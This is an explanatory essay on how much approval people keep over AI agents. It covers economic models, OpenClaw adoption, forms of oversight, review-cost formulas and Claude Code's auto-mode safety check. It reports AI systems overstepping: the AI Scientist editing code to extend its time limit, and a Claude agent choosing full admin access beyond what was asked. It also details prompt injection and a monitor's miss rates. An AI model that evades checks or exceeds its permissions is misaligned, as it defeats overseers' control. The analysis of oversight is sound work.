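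Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain quantities at random each time. Tool World grew by an average of 2.0% a year, barely faster than the 1.8% he projects without AI, and Agent World grew by 5.8%. By 2045, Agent World's economy was about 3.6 times as large on average, but a minority of runs with explosive growth make that average much higher. At the median growth rates, 4.6% for Agent World and 2.0% for Tool World, Agent World's economy would be about 65% larger after 20 years. Tool World did better in about 2% of the runs, in which the agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

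The size of the gap depends heavily on how Sytsma defines the two worlds. He calls Agent World's faster growth unsurprising, because he ties Tool World but not Agent World to human population growth. He also assumes that agents are safe, that they can replace people perfectly and that the economy adjusts without disruption. The most influential input is the number of agents that a given amount of computing power can support. He has no direct evidence for this number and varies it a thousandfold.

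Sytsma does not model agents that work alone within limits while people monitor them, though this is the choice most companies face. His gap therefore measures what a company loses by not using autonomous agents at all, which is far more than it loses by restricting an agent's access to its database.

Sytsma also calculated that, to justify choosing Tool World, its safety benefits would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the annual output of 2025, depending on how much society dislikes risk. He notes that this could be a low price for avoiding a catastrophe. But all of society would share that benefit, while each company that used agents would keep much of its own gain.

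### Three replies

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, accepts that agents are useful and that people need not approve everything, but he disagrees with Gwern about where their intelligence comes from. He thinks the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a very large model to make predictions from a fixed collection of data. He estimates that 99.9% of the computing power behind GPT-3.5, the model that first ran ChatGPT, went into learning to predict the next piece of text. A light "adapter" then made the model useful as a chatbot. An agent could rely on a large model of this kind for most of its thinking.

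Barak's reply weakens the claim that only systems that act can become highly intelligent, although developers have since put more of their computing power into training by trial and error. It weakens the economic argument much less. As the billing session showed, a model that only writes text becomes an agent once a program carries out its requests. If that program is cheap to build, a company can keep most of the intelligence in a passive model and still let the agent work without approval.

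The engineer Eric Drexler expects narrow AI services to meet most demand. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he describes an economy of many systems that each perform a limited task. Gwern's essay summarises the work as an argument that narrow tool AI will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Commercial coding agents partly fit Drexler's description, since the billing agent gets one fault to repair and stops when it has finished.

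An agent with a bounded task can still do harm, such as emptying the customer database while repairing the fault. Many bounded services may also behave like one agent when a company connects them, as in Carlsmith's example of the divided chief executive. Drexler's reply, like Grace's argument, gives a reason to doubt that buyers will want AI with open-ended goals, but it gives no reason to expect that they will approve each step of a limited task.

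The most practical reply relies on Gwern's own condition that agents must not be considerably worse. A fast agent that makes expensive mistakes can be worth less than a slow one. If dropping approval saves the billing developer 50 minutes per session but causes a $10,000 mistake in one session out of 100, the company loses an average of $100 for every 50 minutes saved. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that sellers sometimes make a similar calculation. This argument for keeping approval holds only while people catch enough of the mistakes, and Gwern expects that to change as models improve.

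### OpenClaw in homes and companies

OpenClaw, a free agent released in November 2025, is a recent test of how much control people will give up. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. People use it to clear inboxes, book flights and make purchases. Sims, in *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) can manage your entire digital life*, reported that using all its functions required giving it unrestricted access to the user's files, apps and logins, and that some people had given it their credit card details.

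Those users had plenty of warning. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, admitted that no set-up was "perfectly secure", according to Geo News' *Is OpenClaw, AI agent formerly known as Clawdbot, safe to use?* (2026). SlashGear's *The Hottest New AI Agent Is Here* reported that he also described it as a hobbyist project not meant for non-technical users. Security researchers warned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. OpenClaw's project page nevertheless drew two million visitors in one week. By August 2026, more than 370,000 people had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub, a sign of great interest, though not all of them necessarily use it.

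Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, studied 73,093 Reddit posts and comments by people who had used OpenClaw or tried to. They had an AI model identify what each person cared about and whether they had got it. People mostly got what they wanted when they wrote about how well the agent did its tasks (67.7% of posts), but rarely when they wrote about exposure to risk (10.7%). The second figure is low partly because people tend to mention risk when something has worried them. A large share of the discussion was about the conditions users set before the agent started, such as what it could reach, what it would cost and when it had to ask. These users evidently still cared about control, though many went ahead with less of it than they wanted. People who rejected OpenClaw because of the risks would rarely appear in such a sample.

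Many companies were stricter. An unnamed executive at Meta told his team to keep OpenClaw off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs, according to Libero's *Perché Meta vuole bandire OpenClaw*. Security may not have been Meta's only reason, since Libero also reports that the company had tried and failed to buy OpenClaw. The chief executive of Valere, another technology company that banned it, feared that an agent on a developer's machine could reach customers' credit card data. Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received warnings against installing it on office devices, according to The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*.

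The controllability argument would predict this difference, because companies have more to lose than hobbyists and employ people to think about security. But staff do not always follow company policy. Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* explains that employees can set up OpenClaw without the IT department because it runs locally. Sims reported that a fifth of the security company Token's clients were using it, possibly without approval. A ban also covers only a company's own systems. An individual who gives an agent access to an inbox exposes the messages of everyone who has written to them, including people at companies that ban the agent.

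Companies also found ways to profit from other people's demand for autonomy. The Chinese technology companies Tencent and JD.com released their own OpenClaw apps, and several local governments subsidized businesses that built on OpenClaw, even as central authorities restricted its use in state offices. Massive, a start-up that provides internet connections through other computers, told its 20 employees in January to keep OpenClaw off all company hardware. According to an Ars Technica report reposted on SoylentNews, Massive then tested the agent on isolated machines and within weeks released ClawPod, which lets OpenClaw agents browse the web through Massive's service. Massive still did not allow OpenClaw on its own systems without protections.

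## The view that oversight can move from single actions to limits and results

Gwern and Hendrycks think a buyer gives up control by dropping an approval step, but Narayanan and Kapoor see per-action approval as only one of many forms of control. Anthropic takes a similar position in its February 2026 study, where it says effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and does not require a person to approve every action. It advises policymakers against making such approval compulsory and argues that the rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that advice, so the claim needs independent support.

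An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing agents. Under the tenth, people should similarly make decisions at set points in a long task, because they can't approve every step. These points should depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Under the same principle, a company should relax approval requirements only as an agent proves reliable, which is known as graduated autonomy.

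A good record is weaker evidence than it looks when failures are rare. If the billing agent completes 100 sessions without a harmful error, it could still make one in as many as 3% of sessions (at the 95% confidence level). The record is also weak evidence of how a replacement model would perform.

Developers do not yet seem to share a rule for when to give an agent more freedom. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how much autonomy they allowed in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between kinds of work explained 2.1%. Some developers may have had better agents, but personal habit probably explains part of the difference between developers.

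### Six forms of oversight

What a form of oversight can catch depends on who decides and when. The table applies six forms to the billing session.

| Form | Who decides, and when | An error it can catch | An error that appears only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The developer, before each action | A command that emails every customer | A rounding mistake inside a script with a harmless name |
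| Review of plans | The developer, before work starts | A plan to refund everyone who changed plans in March | A step that the agent adds along the way |
| Live monitoring | The developer, while the agent works | An agent that has begun rewriting the tax calculations | An email that goes out before she has read the log |
| Review in batches | The developer, after a block of work and before its release | A repair that covers upgrades but not downgrades | A password file that the agent read while editing |
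| AI-assisted review | A second AI model, before or after an action, under rules that people set | A missing safety check somewhere in the 40 edits | A mistake that both models make |
| The agent stopping to ask | The agent, when it is uncertain | A refund to a closed account, where the instructions are unclear | A wrong assumption that the agent does not question |

Requiring approval before each action is the only form of oversight that lets a person see every step before it takes effect. But a permission request shows a command, which may not reveal the harm it would do. A developer can approve "run the balance script" without learning that the script rounds every refund up.

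Reviewing a plan lets her correct a mistaken goal before the agent has done any work, but she may later mistake the plan for a record of what happened. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Several judged an agent's work by its plan, and one said of the steps, "I don't care what it does in between."

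Limits fixed in advance have a similar weakness if the agent can change them. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found in the summer of 2025 that developers rarely monitored agents live, partly because they gave the agents small tasks that finished quickly. Developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. A year later, 57% of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Respondents may have overstated their vigilance, or they may have had longer tasks to watch than the developers in the earlier study. They intervened mostly because the agent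 had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction (65%), and less often because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

In the user studies behind *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small errors with large effects even when they read a detailed display of an agent's steps. Passi and Singh give an example of how much there is to read. Researchers asked five cooperating agents which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long.

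Review in batches gives the developer a finished piece of work, such as the 40 edits with their test results, so she can see whether the parts fit together. But a correct result can hide a bad method. At a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers found only by going through the agent's steps that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, one that happened to be close to average. In the billing session, an agent that handles one customer correctly by luck could pass review in the same way.

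Some actions leave no trace in the finished work. If the agent read a password file, the 40 edits would not show it, and the company would need a log of the agent's actions to find out. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey kept or audited such logs.

AI-assisted review addresses the shortage of human attention, since a second model can read all 40 edits and the whole log. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that review was the supervisory task that developers handed to agents most extensively. Some developers still read the work themselves after several rounds of agent review, because "agents and humans catch different types of errors". The practice may not be widespread, since only 12% of Wu and colleagues' respondents relied on another AI tool to review code. A second model is also less independent than a second person if it was trained on data similar to the first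 model's. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he had more confidence in a result when two agents gave similar answers, but two agents can make the same mistake.

If an agent stops to ask when it needs a decision, a person doesn't have to watch it. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that the model has some sense of when it is uncertain, although Anthropic concedes that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. But this arrangement lets the agent decide when to consult the person. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it went ahead without checking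 back.

### Seven decisions instead of 200

The billing developer can combine these forms. She approves the plan, reviews the edits and test results as one batch, and then approves each of the five actions that reach beyond her own copy of the code. That makes seven decisions, compared with 200 if she approved every action. The 200 approvals would take 50 minutes. If she spent that time on the seven decisions, she would have about seven minutes for each, enough to open the balance script and read it. She would probably catch more errors, and the agent would do far more between decisions.

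This is the best case for the view that buyers can have more autonomy without less control, but it depends on the developer using the 40 minutes she saves on approvals for other oversight, and she may well spend them on another task. Wu and colleagues looked for evidence that developers who allow more autonomy make up for it elsewhere and found none. Greater autonomy went with more approvals without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, and it had no significant link with the use of safeguards in any of 110. The data are self-reported, the sample does not represent all developers, and the survey cannot show that autonomy caused the less careful approvals.

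People are also less involved in harder tasks. Anthropic estimated that a person had some part in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks in its API sample, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic attributes the difference to step-by-step approval becoming less practical as the number of steps grows. Its data on supervision by experienced users comes from programming, where people can run the code to see whether it works. It expects the move away from approval to be slower or different in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

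### The case that oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make good oversight harder, no matter how often the agents ask for approval. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's observation in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails, and they conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". After an agent has maintained the billing code for a year, the developer still has to judge its plans and batches, but with a year less practice working on that code herself.

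The evidence for this decline is mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on the loss of skills in other automated work, early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' own accounts of struggling to stay attentive. None of these measures whether people who supervise agents catch fewer errors over time. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues come closer, because one developer took a long time to make a change as small as a font size in code an agent had written. But that developer may have struggled because someone else's code is hard to read, which was true before agents existed. Passi co-wrote the interview study and *The Oversight Fallacy* as well as this paper, so the three agree partly because they share an author.

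Mitchell and colleagues also object that developers design the interfaces around the agent. The screen displays the agent's reasoning, its plan and the tools it uses, and the overseer must work out which of these matter. The billing developer might scroll through 200 lines of activity when she needs only the one showing that the script will change 4,000 balances, although the fault affected only 300 customers. Passi and Singh make the same complaint and think developers rely on confirmation prompts partly because a clear summary of the agent's work is harder to build.

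A company can therefore appoint an overseer who is unable to oversee the system. Passi and Singh list four things an effective overseer needs: knowledge of what the system can do, the ability to see what it is doing, control over it, and time to step in. A manager who signs off on 50 billing sessions a day has the authority to stop any of them but no way of knowing which one to stop. If one goes wrong, she may be blamed for a failure she had little chance of preventing, a position Passi and Singh call a "moral crumple zone".

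Poor oversight could also affect the agent itself. Many AI companies train models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues worry that these companies may treat a tired user's approval as a sign of good work. They suggest that training could then favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which could make the next user less careful. AI companies could break this loop by checking approvals against an independent measure of whether the work was right.

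### Remedies and their cost

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. One, strategic friction, makes the overseer think before she approves. For example, the billing developer writes down how many balances she expects the script to change before the agent shows her its own count. Another, decision design, saves her attention for actions that need judgment and uses firm limits, batches and automatic checks for the rest. A third, behavioural monitoring, tests the overseer, for instance by planting a wrong refund in a batch to see whether she finds it.

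The other three groups concern how a company organises the work. Training includes regular practice at the task without AI. Scheduling provides breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks. Role design assigns approval to someone who understands billing, does not benefit when the agent's work is accepted and has no target for the number of sessions completed.

Some of these remedies reduce the benefit the buyer paid for. A company whose developers repair billing faults by hand every month has less of their time for other work, and hiring a reviewer with no stake in the project adds a salary. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that early evidence suggests people dislike systems that stop them from relying too heavily on AI. Passi and Singh think market incentives often reward agents that finish work smoothly over agents whose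 work people can inspect. If so, demand for control will not reliably lead vendors to build controls that slow customers down.

Some people expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem more easily. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but argue that explanations can be wrong or lead to unearned trust, and that no interface can prevent fatigue in a long session. They also reject the idea that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because search engine users only have to judge results, while someone overseeing an agent has to follow a plan as it is carried out.

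### Approval as promised and approval as practised

The two sides recommend many of the same things. Mitchell and colleagues want firm limits and review in batches, Passi and Singh accept that agents lose much of their value if people review every action, and Anthropic says that oversight takes more than putting a person in the approval chain. The sides disagree about the baseline that newer forms of oversight must outperform.

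Anthropic's case against approving single actions is strongest when applied to how people approve them in practice. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. If the billing developer would approve most of the 200 requests without close review anyway, she gives up little by replacing them with seven decisions she takes seriously.

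Mitchell and colleagues judge the newer forms of oversight by the standard that approval was supposed to meet, which is that a person understands what the agent is doing and can stop it in time. They point out that the European Union's AI Act requires roughly this for high-risk systems. A developer who only occasionally glances at a log doesn't meet that standard, even if she does better than one who approves every action without reading it.

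Approval as people actually practise it is the fairer comparison for a company choosing its settings, because the company can't hire a developer who reads 200 requests with equal care. The controllability argument has to meet the higher standard of careful approval, because a method can improve on careless approval and still let serious errors through.

An experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows which errors those are likely to be. Thirty-six people worked on programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, either because they ran only generic checks or because they misread the evidence.

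## When checking each action costs more than it saves

A check that misses a defect takes as much of the reviewer's time as one that finds it. Gwern objects to approval because it slows agents down, but a buyer may also drop approval because it costs more than the losses it prevents. Simple arithmetic shows when that happens, and when a buyer will drop a check that other people would want it to keep.

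### How much to review if reviewers catch everything

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a formula for the average cost of an agent's actions. Part of the cost is reviewers' time, and the rest is harm from actions that nobody reviewed:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here, *a* is the share of actions that run without review, and *c* is the cost of reviewing one action. The expected harm of an unreviewed action is *h*, the chance that it goes wrong multiplied by the loss if it does. β measures how far errors spread. An error does more damage when nobody reviews the actions that follow it, so each unreviewed action becomes more harmful as *a* grows. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that relies on a bad supplier page and places forty orders before anyone looks, whereas a clerk who misread the page would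 place one.

If errors don't spread, β is zero. Each additional unreviewed action then saves c and costs h, so the company should review everything if h is larger than c and nothing if h is smaller. If errors do spread, the cheapest share lies where a slight increase in a would neither raise nor lower the total cost. Setting the slope of T(a) to zero gives that share, a*:

−c + h + 2βha* = 0, so a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

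Darapaneni and colleagues use β = 1.5 for illustration. At that value, if the expected harm h is 80% of the review cost c, a* is 0.2/2.4, or about 8%, and the company reviews nearly everything. If h is 30% of c, a* is 78%. At 25%, a* reaches 100% and the company should stop reviewing altogether. For any β, this happens once h falls to c/(1 + 2β).

Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that when harm per action (h) is below the review cost (c), "some autonomy pays, but full autonomy does not". With β = 1.5, their formula supports this only when h is above c/4. Below that level, full autonomy costs least, which they do not discuss. Just above it, partial review is hardly worth organising. At h = 0.3c, the best mixture is to review 22% of actions, which costs 0.73c per action, about 3% less than the 0.75c it costs to review none.

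The formula also predicts that companies will review less as agents improve. Better models make fewer mistakes, which lowers h, while an hour of a reviewer's time costs the same. If an agent's expected harm falls from twice the review cost to a fifth of it, the company goes from reviewing everything to reviewing nothing, even if it cares just as much about errors.

The calculation so far treats every action as equally risky, but Darapaneni and colleagues recommend setting autonomy separately for each class of action. They read European data protection law as requiring a person to review decisions that have legal effects on someone, whatever the review costs. They also admit that nobody has estimated h or β for a working agent, so a company cannot yet use the formula to calculate its own percentage.

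### What an imperfect check is worth

The formula assumes that reviewers stop every error they see. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) make a similar assumption in *The Stochastic Gap*, which applies a cost model to 251,734 purchasing cases from a multinational company. The model assigns a low cost to each step an agent takes alone, a higher cost to each step it hands to a person, and a penalty to each error it makes alone. But when they estimate how many cases would finish safely, they count every step a person handles as correct.

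Let q be the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops. Reviewing an action now prevents only qh of harm and still costs c, so if errors don't spread, review pays only when

qh > c

Suppose the billing developer approves all 200 actions and spends 30 seconds on each, twice the time assumed earlier. At $90 an hour, each review costs $0.75, and the 100 minutes she spends reviewing the whole session cost $150. If each action has a 0.1% chance of causing a $5,000 loss, the expected harm is $5 per action. The $5,000 includes any damage that spreads from the error, so the calculation needs no separate β.

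If the developer catches everything, she prevents $5 of harm for every $0.75 she spends on approval. If she catches 13.6%, as paid testers did in the experiment behind Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, she prevents $0.68, so approval costs more than it saves.

| | Cost of review | Expected loss | Total for the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
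| Reviewer who catches everything | $150 | $0 | $150 |
| Reviewer who catches 13.6% | $150 | $864 | $1,014 |

With a 13.6% catch rate, the developer would have to spend about $5,500 reading about 7,350 requests to prevent one $5,000 loss. A 15% catch rate would be enough to break even.

Dropping approval doesn't make this agent safe. An expected loss of $1,000 per session is probably more than the repair is worth, so the company has good reason to find another form of control or do without the agent.

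The developer could also keep approval only for the five actions that affect anything beyond her own copy of the code. If all the risk comes from those five, each has an expected harm of $200. Reviewing them takes two and a half minutes, costs $3.75 and prevents $136 of expected harm, even at a catch rate of 13.6%. She could spend five minutes on each, for $37.50 in total, and would still come out ahead if she caught 4% of the harm.

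Some buyers have to meet a standard of quality, and a weak reviewer can put that standard out of reach at any price. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives the smallest share of an agent's outputs that reviewers must check:

minimum share = (target − agent's own success rate) / (agent's own error rate × q)

If an agent is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of the errors in the outputs they check, they must check 85% of outputs to reach an 80% success rate. If they catch only 13.6%, they would need to check about 400% of outputs, and checking all of them would raise the success rate only to 61%.

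### When other people bear the loss

So far we have assumed that the buyer pays for every loss its agent causes. Suppose instead that it bears a share s of the harm. The buyer will review an action if sqh exceeds c, but society gains from the review if qh exceeds c.

If an action has an expected harm of $50, reviewing it at a catch rate of 13.6% prevents $6.80 of harm. A company that would bear the whole loss should pay the $0.75 that a review costs. A company that would bear a tenth of the loss saves itself only $0.68, so it stops reviewing, even though each review would have saved other people $6.12.

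Private choice therefore gives less control than society would want when

sqh < c < qh

If the buyer bears a tenth of the harm, this gap covers expected harms from about $5.50 to $55 per action. Review isn't worth its cost below that range, even counting harm to outsiders, and above it the buyer reviews in its own interest. If reviewers caught everything, the gap would run from $0.75 to $7.50. Better checks would therefore protect outsiders from the more serious harms even if the buyer's motives stayed the same, though the top of the gap would still be ten times the bottom.

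A buyer outside the gap may still review too briefly. Suppose the expected harm is $100 and the buyer spends 30 seconds reviewing each action, which saves it $1.36. A further minute of reading would cost $1.50 and raise the catch rate by five percentage points, preventing $5 of harm. A buyer who bears a tenth of the harm would gain only $0.50 from that minute, so it won't pay for it. An outsider who asked whether a person had approved the action would learn that someone had, but not that the review was too brief.

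The buyer's share differs from one action to another, even within the billing session. A wrong refund is the company's own loss. A careless change that let intruders into the customer database would hurt the customers most, through fraud. The share can exceed 1. If a newspaper story about a small leak drove customers to a competitor, the company would lose more than the leak's victims did, and it might review more than society needs.

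The usual legal remedy is liability, which makes the company pay for the harm it does to others. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that this works only if the victim can trace the harm to someone. In their purchasing example, the bad orders resulted from a combination of the supplier's page, the model that followed it, the company that let the agent place orders and the infrequent checks. If victims can prove their case one time in ten, a company that fully compensates those who do can still expect to pay for only a tenth of the harm. A court could multiply the damages by ten to make up for this, but a small company may not have the money.

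Darapaneni and colleagues find detection equally important when the state imposes fines. They assume that a company obeys a rule if obeying costs less than the chance of being caught multiplied by the combined cost of the fine and the damage to its reputation. India's data protection law allows fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees. If a scandal would cost another billion and obeying costs 100 million, a company facing the maximum fine should obey whenever the chance of being caught is above 2.9%. With fines that large, the regulator's ability to find violations affects behaviour more than raising the fine further would.

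### Why an employee might stop checking

The person who reviews an agent's work is usually an employee, who may bear even less of a loss than her employer does. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result, redoing the task if she finds an error. She picks the option that is best for her, given what she gains from success, what she loses from failure, and how much effort each option takes. Her employer judges her by results, has more at stake than she does, and bears only part of the burden of her effort.

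In this model, the worker's gain from handing over work is proportional to how much she hands over. If giving the AI a tenth of her tasks helps her slightly, giving it all of them helps her ten times as much. So she hands over everything or nothing, and a small change in the AI or in her own skill can move her from one to the other.

In an illustrative example from Huang and colleagues, the worker succeeds 75% of the time on her own and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Success is worth 14 points more than failure to her and 26 points more to her employer. Handing over a task without checking it therefore lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, an expected loss of 1.4 points for her and 2.6 for her employer. She still delegates if doing so saves her more than 1.4 points of effort. The employer gives her effort only 30% of the weight she does, so in this example it always loses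 from unchecked delegation.

Suppose a worker is poor at checking, and a task takes her one point of effort. She does it herself, because handing it over would save her that point but lose her 1.4. Then her employer buys a better AI, which succeeds 70% of the time. She would now lose only 0.7 points by handing the task over, so she does, and she doesn't check the result. The better AI has lowered the success rate of her work from 75% to 70%.

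| | AI that succeeds 65% of the time | AI that succeeds 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Worker who is poor at checking | Does the task herself, 75% success | Hands it over unchecked, 70% success |
| Worker who is very good at checking | Hands it over and checks, 81% success | Hands it over and checks, 83% success |

Becoming slightly better at checking can also lower a worker's success rate. With the weaker AI, a worker who scores 0.35 on the model's scale of checking ability, which runs from 0 to 1 in this example, does every task herself. A worker who scores 0.36 hands over every task and checks with about three quarters of the maximum effort. She misses almost two thirds of the AI's errors, and her success rate is 74%, slightly lower than if she had done the work herself. Neither worker is lazy or mistaken about the AI. When Huang and colleagues let workers overestimate the AI, unchecked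 delegation spread further.

This could also explain why some developers in Wu and colleagues' survey often approved actions without close review. They may have been tired, or they may have judged, correctly from their own point of view, that close review wasn't worth the effort. Training them to pay attention would help if they were tired but do little if they had made that judgment.

For the second case, Huang and colleagues suggest giving the worker a larger share of the gain from success or rewarding checking directly. In their example, a modest reward for checking effort enlarges the group of workers who check and shrinks the group whose quality falls. The reward works only if the employer can observe the effort, which is hard with permission requests. The employer can count how many requests a developer approved, but the count is the same whether or not she read them.

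The evidence for the model is slight. Huang and colleagues show how to fit it to data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's predictions, while the AI alone did so in 14. The drop from 17 to 15 fits the argument but could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a test. The model also covers only one worker on one task and assumes that the worker's ability to check does not change with practice.

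### Delay, learning, deterrence and rare harms

The cost formulas include the reviewer's time but not the time the agent spends waiting. Suppose the billing fault overcharges customers by $600 an hour until someone repairs it, and the company has to absorb the cost. The developer's 100 minutes of approvals then add $1,000 to the company's costs. Even a reviewer who caught everything would cost more in time and delay ($1,150) than she saved ($1,000). The formulas therefore understate the cost of approval wherever speed matters, and Gwern and Hendrycks expect speed to matter.

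Approval is also useful beyond the errors it catches, because a review produces information. A developer who reads an agent's requests learns which kinds of action go wrong and can write a rule that blocks them. But corrections can also hide how good the agent really is, which Azevedo calls "masking". In his example, an agent succeeds 67% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, so the finished work is right 90% of the time. A manager who looks only at the finished work may decide that the agent has earned more freedom and drop the reviews, and the success rate would then fall to 67%. To avoid this, the company has to record what the agent did before anyone corrected it.

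A company can tell whether its reviews save more than they cost by counting only the errors that reviewers stop, which is what qh measures. That count is a poor guide to how dangerous the agent is, because at a catch rate of 13.6%, about six harmful actions get through for each one stopped.

Review can also prevent errors by making people expect to be caught. Darapaneni and colleagues describe an auditor who inspects eight of a company's 20 controls each year and spots 80% of the faults in them. A given fault has a 32% chance of discovery in one year and 69% over three, which may persuade the company to repair it before the auditor comes. They don't extend this to AI agents, which they treat as having no interests of their own. But the people around an agent do have interests, and an attacker who relies on prompt injection might give up if approval usually stopped him. A reviewer with a catch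 rate of 13.6% would let him through about six times in seven.

The formulas are least useful for rare disasters, because nobody can estimate h for them. Pal and Bhattacharya's purchasing records contain nearly 1.6 million events, but when they separated cases by details such as value and whether a person or a system was acting, about an eighth of the next steps were of a kind that had occurred fewer than 1,000 times. A thousand examples are too few to measure a 0.1% error rate with any precision.

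Suppose the billing agent has a one in a million chance per action of causing $50 million of damage. The expected harm is $50 per action, the same as in the earlier example, so even a reviewer who catches 13.6% of such errors prevents an average of $6.80 of harm per review, counting everyone affected. After 1,000 sessions, or 200,000 actions, there is about an 82% chance that the agent has caused no such damage. In that case, a company that estimated h from its own record would put it at zero and stop the reviews.

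## What approval prompts catch in practice

In 2026, Anthropic used data on how people answer Claude Code's permission requests to justify dropping most of those requests. A second AI model now decides instead of the user. Anthropic's figures are the most detailed available on how much protection human approval gives.

### From permission requests to auto mode

Claude Code used to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways users could avoid these prompts. They could set up a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and systems the agent can reach, but it needed new configuration for each new capability. Or they could start the program with the "dangerously skip permissions" option, which removed the prompts without adding another safeguard.

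In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced a research preview of auto mode for Team customers. In this mode, a second model checks the agent's riskier actions and allows or blocks them. In June, Anthropic (2026) let companies that use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services turn it on. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans started in auto mode by default, and Anthropic stopped charging those subscribers for the computing power the checks use.

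Anthropic at first left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers, to give their administrators time to review the change, then made it the default for them on 28 September. According to Anthropic's changelog, Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code have since started in auto mode on every plan. Sessions at organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode, and any company can turn auto mode off for its staff. On 22 October Anthropic said it would make the same change to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, and would email Enterprise administrators before the change reached them.

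### How the check decides

In auto mode, the billing agent's 120 reads and 40 edits run without review, because reading changes nothing and the developer can reverse an edit inside her own project. The other 40 actions go to the check, except for runs of the test command if she has written a narrow rule that allows it.

The check receives the developer's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. The drawback is that if the agent tries to cancel "job 123" and the developer never mentioned that job, the check cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

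A model instructed to block when in doubt first makes a quick yes-or-no decision on each action. If it decides to block, it reconsiders the action, reasoning step by step. In Anthropic's tests on its own employees' traffic, the quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second check cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, the second check raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%, which Anthropic accepted to reduce interruptions.

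The check treats any action the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user authorises it. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting the team's shared copies of old code. To clear a block, the user must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and the check blocked it.

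The default rules block changes to live systems, so in the billing session the check would probably stop the script that corrects customers' balances. It would let the agent send its changes to the team's shared code, even directly to the main version. Earlier rules blocked sending changes directly to the main version, so Anthropic has relaxed the check in at least this respect.

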